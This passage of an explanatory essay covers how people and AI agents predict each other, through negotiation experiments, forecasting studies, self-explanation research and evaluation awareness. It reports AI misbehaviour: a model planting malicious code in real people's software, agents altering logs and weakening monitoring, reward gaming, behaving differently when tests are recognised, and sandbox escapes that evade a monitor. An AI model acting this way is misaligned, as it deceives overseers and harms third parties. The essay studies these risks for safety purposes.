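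Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents negotiate over real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each got $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded on Slack for a week without consulting the employees. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

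In the real run, in which people handed over the goods afterwards, every agent was Opus, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Across the experiment, the average price was $18.63 when both agents were Opus and $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer.

That gap of $5.55 overstates the effect of a weaker buyer, because the two groups of deals involved different items. Anthropic also compared prices for the same item across runs, using the 161 items that sold at least twice. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller would have, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are still large compared with the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

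People didn't seem to notice the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. They rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

The experiment provides much less evidence about negotiation between agents of equal ability. The participants were volunteers from the same company, the sums were small, and Anthropic hadn't tried to make the market competitive. The Opus agents were also copies of the same model, so they may have agreed easily because they had the same habits. When Rowan's and Celine's agents, both Opus, negotiated over the folding bike, Celine's asked for $75, Rowan's offered $55, and they split the difference at $65.

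Splitting the difference solves the problem of choosing a deal if both sides follow the convention, but it rewards whoever opens with the more extreme figure. Anthropic's data fit this to some extent. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices, and the instruction itself had no statistically significant effect. An agent whose negotiation failed could usually try someone else, so the market provides little evidence of what two equal agents would do if they could deal only with each other and had committed to incompatible prices.

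### What the theorems assume and deployed systems lack

The positive results for peers describe programs that differ from a deployed AI agent in several ways.

| The theorems assume | Deployed AI agents |
|---|---|
| Each side can read the other's program | Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like code |
| The program shown is the one that acts | The other side usually has to take the owner's word for this |
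| The program doesn't change | Developers update models, and owners change their instructions |
| Both sides know the payoffs | Each side knows its own limits and has a reason to hide them |
| A program can't tell a simulation from the real game | An agent may notice differences and behave accordingly |

Reading a neural network is difficult even with full access to its parameters. Lin and colleagues point out that many different sets of parameters produce the same behaviour, so the parameters are a poor description of that behaviour. A network that took another network's parameters as input would also have to be larger than one that didn't. If two networks each had to take in the other, each would have to grow to accommodate the other's growth. This is the step-counting argument applied to size instead of time. A grounded bot avoids this problem by running its opponent instead of reading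 it, but it needs a working copy, and few companies would give one to a rival.

A readable program is evidence of what an opponent will do only if that program is the one that acts. In the theorems, a referee runs the submitted programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's software did the same, and in Glass's game the judge carries out the written strategy, so no player can publish one strategy and follow another. Glass accepts that strategies which misrepresent their authors would change the result. With a deployed agent, the other side would need to confirm which model is running, with which instructions, and that nobody will change either before the deal is complete. Without that confirmation, each player has what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations, and cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma is no longer an equilibrium.

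A model's behaviour can change even when nobody intends it to. When GENSTRAT replayed some matches with corrected rules, one of seven pairings gave a significantly different result, and the paper suggests that the companies may have altered the models in the meantime. A proof about a model might no longer hold after such a change.

Agents could come closer to meeting the theorems' assumptions by negotiating through something simpler than themselves. Two language models can each write a short program, exchange the programs, and let a trusted third party run them, as Kimi K2 did in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. The programs are readable and fixed, unlike the models that wrote them. But the models still have to decide which programs to submit. If one submits a program for a 60–40 split and the other submits a program for 40–60, neither side will get anything, even though both programs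 work as intended.

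## People predicting AI systems as capable as themselves

People also bargain with AI systems, supervise them and decide whether to release them, all of which requires some idea of what the systems will do. When the novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write something like the story of the first person with artificially amplified intelligence, his editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the position of someone trying to predict a more intelligent agent.

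### Surer of the result than of the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore couldn't have known its moves in advance, at least without a machine's help, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds. But they knew it would try to win, and the better they made it, the more confident they could be that it would win.

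Suppose you give a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make next. If there are 20 legal moves and you can't tell which are more likely, you can give each one 5%. Now imagine a second program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move probably has a strength you missed.

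Vinge's argument doesn't rule out predicting an opponent who is your equal, because copying their moves would only make you as good as you already are. The obstacles are the regress and the limits on simulating an opponent that is also simulating you. You also can't be as confident about the result as you could when one side was more skilled. Two equal chess players can expect to win about equally often, and a surprising move could be either a good idea or a mistake.

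Results are easier to predict when the other agent is working on a task instead of playing against you. A programmer can be fairly sure that an equally good programmer will fix a bug that she could fix herself, without knowing what the new code will look like. In a very simple game like noughts and crosses, people know the best way to play, so even a far more intelligent opponent can't find a better one.

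People who supervise AI systems often want to predict a disposition, which is how often a system does a certain kind of thing in a certain kind of situation. For example, a developer might want to know how often a model will lie under pressure. A forecast of that rate can be accurate even if the developer can't predict any particular reply.

### Where ability is about equal

People and AI systems are now close in skill at forecasting world events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

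The comparison depends on which bots and people take part. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

People and AI systems are less evenly matched in other fields. Chess programs passed the best people long ago, but AI systems' ability at AI research was still uneven in late 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below the company's own researchers and engineers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the next version, Mythos 5.2, substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it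 unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

Two equally good forecasters of world events aren't necessarily good at forecasting each other. A professional forecaster could make a reasonable guess at a good bot's forecast by starting from her own, since both are trying to estimate the same probability. That method fails when they aren't both trying to estimate the same thing, such as when she predicts whether the bot would deceive a user. What each side can find out about the other then matters more, and people and models differ greatly in how much they can find out.

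### Running the model and looking inside it

A developer can copy a model, put the copy in many different situations and watch what it does, while the model has no copy of the developer. This asymmetry resembles the version of matching pennies in which only the Matcher gets its opponent's code, and so wins every time. Vinge's Principle doesn't rule out predicting the model this way, because the developer is using a machine to make the prediction.

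Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour as their forecast, then checked it by running the same graders on real conversations after release.

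When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. An older method, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the older method was right 54% of the time and the new one 92%. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, and even a crude method can predict that. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, but they did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

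The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. With a perfect copy of the setting, their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

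People can also examine a model's internal activity. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) describes small networks that use a language model's activity while it reads a prompt to forecast its activity while it answers. The forecasts contained enough information to help predict behaviours such as deception.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict a model's behaviour even earlier, before developers train it on new data. This can matter because training on data with one narrow flaw sometimes makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The paper sets more than 5,000 forecasting questions about 17 models and 32 datasets. In its own method, a language model reads the data and rates how strongly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula learned from earlier cases combines this rating with how common the failure is and how prone the model already was to it. The results were promising but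 not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data.

### Asking the model what it will do

Most people who deal with an AI system can't copy it or see its internal activity, but they can ask it to explain itself. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The participants first saw the model's answer to one question and guessed how it would answer a variation. They then did the same with the model's explanation of its first answer.

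| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. Accuracy also varied with the kind of question. People were right 82% of the time when the variation changed a word like "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, when it changed an assumption behind the question, such as replacing a king of France with a president. GPT-4 is an old model and the participants were volunteers, so experts might predict a current model better.

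A model's direct statements about its own behaviour aren't much more useful. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how twelve models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) behaved in nine evaluations. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, in each of many school and university subjects. The paper then tested several ways of predicting which conditions would produce the most of each behaviour. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

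| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
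| The model's behaviour in newly written, similar situations | 0.14 |
| Other models' measured behaviour in the same test | 0.53 |

The models' answers seem to reflect roughly how AI assistants behave, but little of how they differ from one another. The models were also biased in their own favour, estimating lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. The newest models described their own behaviour no more accurately than the smaller ones did.

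Other models' behaviour was the best guide on average to how a model would behave, but it helped only where models resemble each other. Its correlation with the model's own behaviour was 0.89 for gaming rewards and −0.09 in one test of whether agents follow a company's policies. In that kind of test, almost all of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model.

Researchers were already debating whether models have any special access to themselves. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that model. Song and colleagues replied that a model predicts any similar model well, and that it is most similar to itself. Blandfort and Pawar's results fit this reply, since a model's answers about itself predicted other models'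 behaviour almost as well as its own.

Greater ability can make a system easier to predict in some ways. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), an observer infers a model's beliefs about a case from some of its outputs and uses them to predict an unseen decision. This works much better for more capable models, presumably because their decisions fit their beliefs more consistently. Deep Blue's programmers had the same kind of knowledge, since they could explain how the program chose a move without knowing which move it would choose.

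### When a model recognises a test

Models have the advantage of having read an enormous amount about people, though this doesn't automatically make them good at predicting individuals. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, note that language models often misrepresent individuals and distort the statistics of whole populations. Chiron, which they trained specifically to predict human behaviour, predicted individual behaviour up to 28.4% better than leading general models and cut the error in estimating the effects found in social science experiments by more than 80%. A system that predicts people much better than they predict it could exploit the difference, as the deeper-reasoning senders did in the simulated ultimatum game.

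A more immediate problem is that models can often tell when people are testing them. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release with alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, as the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

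Testing is useful only if behaviour in tests predicts behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a model shows no sabotage in 1,000 test runs. If the runs are like real use, the true rate of sabotage is very probably below 0.3%. But suppose the model recognised 960 of the runs as tests, and might behave differently when it recognises a test. Then only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and they show only that its rate of sabotage in such situations is probably below about 7%. Adding more runs of the same kind helps very little, because the model will recognise most of those too.

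This is close to the worst case, since a model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it or acting on it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) study whether models can distinguish evaluations from real use and whether they tend to do so. We can't infer from either measurement how much the distinction changes what a model does.

Anthropic has looked inside its models to find out whether awareness of being tested affects their choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a real choice it made. But cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how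 much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a deceptive model could behave well in evaluations and differently once in use. In an extreme case, the model could change its behaviour in use without changing its test results, so the tests would reveal nothing about that behaviour. The undetectable-deviation theorem covers players who can do this. Ivanov points out in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo had already cited the model's awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

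A model can also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

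Newer models behaved better in this respect, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the evaluation. The test results would look the same either way, but only better training is a reason to expect better behaviour in real use.

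People's greatest advantage is that they can run the model as often as they like, but a model that can recognize tests undermines this. Like the grounded bot, people who use this approach depend on the other side being unable to tell a simulation from the real thing. Developers can restore some of the advantage by making tests more realistic. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations to models, the models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in ordinary use. But that method covers only a single reply, and the files, websites and other tools that an agent uses over a long task are harder to fake.

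Apollo Research argues that outside testers need to be able to examine and alter a model's internal activity to detect awareness the model doesn't put into words. Reading its written reasoning may become less useful. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. No earlier model in the tests had got beyond about 6 minutes. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

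### Do the impossibility theorems matter here?

The theorems may well matter little in practice. The contrarian program consults the prediction about itself and does the opposite, but real AI systems rarely have the means or a reason to do this. A coding assistant that people expect to fix a bug gains nothing by leaving it unfixed. It also usually couldn't reproduce its developers' forecast, because it lacks their data and methods.

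The errors in these experiments also have more ordinary explanations. OpenAI's worst forecast seems to have failed because the simulated setting was inaccurate, and Hong and Roth's participants struggled when a question's assumptions changed. None of the experiments found a model that worked out a forecast about itself and then defied it. A theorem showing that every predictor fails at least once doesn't explain why people mispredicted 39% of GPT-4's answers.

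On the other hand, people most need to predict a system that might do something they would stop if they saw it coming, and such a system gains from a wrong prediction, just as the Mismatcher does. It could behave as expected 9,999 times out of 10,000 and deviate only when it matters, and its developers' forecasts would be almost perfectly accurate until then. It could do this without knowing exactly what they predict, as long as it could tell when they were checking.

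Some behaviour of current models points in this direction. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, and that some had tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' written reasoning was still easy to follow in those cases, and METR found no evidence that models had successfully tampered with their reasoning. This is evidence that models respond to monitoring, but it falls well short of showing a settled plan to mislead people. The second argument still matters more for safety decisions, because a developer can't assume that a system has no such plan when the only evidence comes from testing that system.

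People can protect themselves to some extent without predicting the system at all, in the same way that a player in matching pennies can toss a coin. Suppose a system gains 1 from misbehaving unnoticed and loses 9 if people catch it, and they inspect a randomly chosen share *a* of its real work. Its expected gain from misbehaving is

(1 − *a*) − 9*a* = 1 − 10*a*,

so misbehaving doesn't pay if they inspect more than 10% of the work. The system can't recognise these inspections as tests, because the work is real and people choose what to inspect afterwards.

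The calculation assumes that the system cares about the penalty and that an inspection always finds the misbehaviour. If inspections find only half of it, people have to check more than 20% of the work. AISI measured how often an automated monitor misses escapes from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do. The researchers told the models to try to escape, and the monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested lacked its usual safeguards but still refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.
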